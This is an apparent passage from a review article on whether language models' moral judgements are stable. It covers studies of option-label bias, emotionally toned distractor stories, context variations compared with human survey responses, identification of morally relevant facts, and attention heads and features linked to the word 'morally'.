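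| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Outcomes in the opposite order | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Instruction to use one word turned into a question | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| Same choice under all 16 versions of the prompt | 0 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 12.6 |

Mistral changed its choice in 78% of dilemmas when the outcomes swapped places, so it mostly kept choosing the same label. When the options were labelled with letters, Llama 2 almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

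The last row is a strict test because the model must keep the same choice under all 15 alternative versions of a dilemma. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 12.6% of dilemmas. On average, each version changed its choice in about 21% of dilemmas, so if those changes were independent, it would have kept the same choice under all 15 only about 3% of the time (0.79¹⁵). The higher actual figure suggests that the changes are concentrated in certain dilemmas, presumably the ones where the model has no strong preference.

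Oh and Demberg also found that an earlier study of these dilemmas had reported a preference for a label as a moral preference. In that study's data, "Case 1" saved the larger group about 75% of the time and tended to save pets rather than humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favour saving more lives and to favour pets over humans. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some models showed hardly any preferences.

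They conclude that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. That seems too strong for the largest model, which was fairly consistent about saving more lives and about saving humans over pets. The dilemmas were also deliberately hard, and the researchers report that accuracy stayed high across prompts when one option harmed people and the other harmed nobody. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may be more consistent.

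### Irrelevant events before the question

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) placed short stories before moral questions. The researchers chose 30 texts that people had rated for emotional tone, describing things such as a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They left out serious events like a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with three or four billion parameters, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

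The stories sometimes changed the answers considerably. In dilemmas where both actions break a moral rule, the average shift was 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B 30 points less likely to choose the right action. On situations from the Norm Bank, they made Gemma-3-4B 48 points more likely to answer "it's wrong".

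The two largest effects probably have different causes. For Llama, the unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than the neutral ones did, so most of the 30-point drop came from adding any story at all. For Gemma, the neutral stories slightly lowered the probability of "it's wrong", so the effect came from the emotional tone. A model that condemns an act because someone mentioned a bad smell is relying on an irrelevant cue, much like a classifier that reacts to "cigarette", although here the cue is outside the description of the act.

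On 250 longer posts from AITA, the stories still shifted verdicts by up to 28 points, but mostly not in a consistent direction. Unpleasant and pleasant images had effects similar to those of the texts, but weaker.

GPT-4.1 was consistently less affected than the small models, and Shaw and colleagues say it isn't clear how far their results apply to larger models. The larger open models tended to be less sensitive, but there were exceptions.

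Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Letting Qwen3-4B reason first made little difference. In one case, the distractor was about a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, and Qwen's reasoning suggested that this might have put the user in a bad mood. It was predicting what an annoyed person would do, although the question was what the person should do. This may be a poor moral judgement even if it is a sensible prediction, given that models learn from text in which people often behave badly after bad experiences.

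### Context that may matter

A model that changes its moral judgement when the context changes is not always making a mistake. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, March 2026) tested how 22 models respond to added details that many people would consider relevant. In one base scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each scenario. One spells out the good that breaking the rule would do, one adds a vivid description of suffering, and one turns strangers into family.

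They defined the shift as

p(breaking the rule | variation) − p(breaking the rule | base scenario)

and averaged it over 302 base scenarios, not all of which had every variation. To keep the choice of label or wording from affecting the result, they asked each question in three forms and with the options in both orders, ten times each.

Nearly all the models shifted toward breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 points. Models that followed rules strictly in the base scenarios shifted about as much as the others. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive.

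These shifts alone do not show that the models rely on shortcuts, since someone who believes in special duties to family has a reason to judge the third variation differently. The shift in response to vivid suffering is harder to defend, because the researchers kept the outcomes the same, though a vivid description may remind a reader how bad an outcome is. The study therefore measures how sensitive the models' judgements are to these variations, but not how much of that sensitivity is appropriate.

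### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

The distractors in the previous tests were separate from the moral question. In real situations, a model also has to work out which facts matter. According to Snoswell and colleagues, almost none of the 69 evaluations they surveyed require this, because the relevant features already stand out in the scenarios.

In *Discerning What Matters*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues asked six models and a group of non-experts to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. In each experiment, nearly 600 people, also non-experts, then compared pairs of answers.

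The first experiment used 12 published scenarios, some of them from Moral Stories. The judges rated four of the six models above the non-experts at identifying relevant features, and none below them. The second used 12 new scenarios that contained irrelevant details but no morally loaded words. The judges rated three models below the non-experts (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3), and the other three did about as well as the non-experts.

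The paper reports each difference as a coefficient β. The logistic formula that turns word weights into a probability of "wrong" also converts β into the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one. GPT-4o's lead in the first experiment (β = 0.33) corresponds to a 58% chance, and Claude's deficit in the second (β = −0.35) to a 41% chance. The reversal is modest and applies mainly to identifying and weighing features, since no model was worse than the non-experts at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

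The result fits the idea that the models had relied on moral vocabulary to find the relevant facts. But the new scenarios differed from the published ones in other ways too. The models can't have seen them before, so the drop could also have occurred because they had no memorised discussion to draw on. Testing new scenarios with and without the loaded words would separate the two explanations.

Kilov and colleagues also chose the best of several human answers for each scenario, but used the first answer from each model. This set the human standard above that of a typical person, but it did so in both experiments, so it can't explain the reversal by itself. More worryingly, professional moral philosophers' answers did no better than non-experts' answers. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help with this task, or lay judges comparing short answers don't recognise the kind of skill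 it gives.

### Do people shift too?

A common reply to such findings is that human judgement is no more stable, so a model whose judgements shift with the surroundings may simply be like us. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells, such as cinnamon rolls, and passers-by were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

Few of the studies can test this, because most did not test the same changes on people. Shaw and colleagues did not compare models with people, and the experiments they cite mostly measured helping or political attitudes rather than judgements of someone else's conduct. Oh and Demberg report human preferences in the car dilemmas for reference, but did not test whether people's choices change with the labels. They do cite earlier research on surveys in which models reacted to typos and similar changes known not to affect people.

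Kilov and colleagues compared models with people on the same scenarios, but they measured the quality of answers rather than how much a verdict changes.

The most direct comparison is a survey of 132 people by Sauter and Schirmer, covering 20 of their scenarios. Each person saw only one version of each scenario. People shifted by about as much as the models, but for different reasons:

| Variation | Average shift in people's answers |
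|---|---|
| Strangers become family | 12.2 points |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 points |
| Benefits spelled out | 8.3 points |

Most models reacted most strongly to the benefits, which affected people least. Models that agreed with people in the base scenarios did not necessarily shift in the same scenarios as people. The correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts and people's ranged from 0.09 to 0.40, depending on the variation. With at most 20 scenarios, even 0.40 could easily be due to chance, so the survey can't rank the models reliably.

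The reply is therefore somewhat convincing for context that people find relevant, but not very convincing for option labels. It also matters whether the model is meant to predict people's reactions or to give advice, as it does with gender bias in a forum's votes.

### Inside the models

The tests so far compare inputs with outputs. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, a study from November 2026, examined the processing between the two in 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Liga, Yu and Magnini wanted to know whether the parts of a network that influence moral answers respond to moral content, to any judgement of good and bad, or just to the word "morally".

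The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child". Other pairs involved different standards, such as etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party) and prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip). Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 pairs.

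To find out which attention heads matter, they ran a model on the worse phrase but copied in the output of one head from its run on the better phrase. They then measured how far the answer moved towards words like "good" and "acceptable". If e_ih is the effect of head *h* on pair *i*, the head's share of the total is

|e_ih| / Σ |e_ih′|

where the sum covers all heads in the model. Using shares matters because nearly every head had a larger raw effect on moral prompts than on the original neutral ones, which would have made most of the network look moral.

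In an earlier search, the researchers had picked ten heads in each model that seemed specifically moral. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about etiquette, prudence, aesthetics and evidence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "morally" and 0.90 without the word. On sentences from ETHICS, removing the heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

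The second part of the study examined features. Each feature is a pattern from a long learned list, and a combination of a few such patterns describes a network's internal state. Researchers sometimes call a feature moral if it is active on moral texts and inactive on neutral ones. But in the original search, all the moral prompts ended in "morally", while the neutral ones ended in words like "typically".

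That was an artefact like those in moral datasets. In one model, the average activity of 91 supposedly moral features fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally" at the end of the moral prompts, and rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the neutral prompts ended in "morally". The features were nearly as active for a sentence about a harvest after steady rain as for one about comforting a child when both ended in "morally".

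This does not show that the models' verdicts depend on that word. Given only a phrase followed by "is", the models still leaned towards positive words for the better version in 94% to 97% of pairs. They also named the standard the annotators had chosen 81% to 92% of the time. The features represented the difference between the two versions of a pair poorly, so they may be a bad guide to how the models reach a verdict.

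Shared attention heads also do not show that a model relies on shortcuts, since people may use the same mental processes to judge a theft and a rude remark. But without the word "morally", the same heads had as large a share for pairs about good and bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, as for pairs about conduct. This suggests how a shortcut could arise, since a model that uses the same heads to evaluate events and actions might judge an innocent person badly because of an unhappy outcome, as classifiers trained on Moral Stories seem to do. The study did not test this.

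Its main pairs are also a weak test of cue dependence, because in many of them a single word is enough to identify the right answer. A program could choose correctly just by rating "comforting" as nicer than "mocking". A stronger test would apply the same method to pairs like the cigarette on the way into or out of the taxi, where no single word contains the important fact. The researchers also gave all the models, including those trained as chatbots, plain text to complete, so the results may not apply to larger models answering a user's question.
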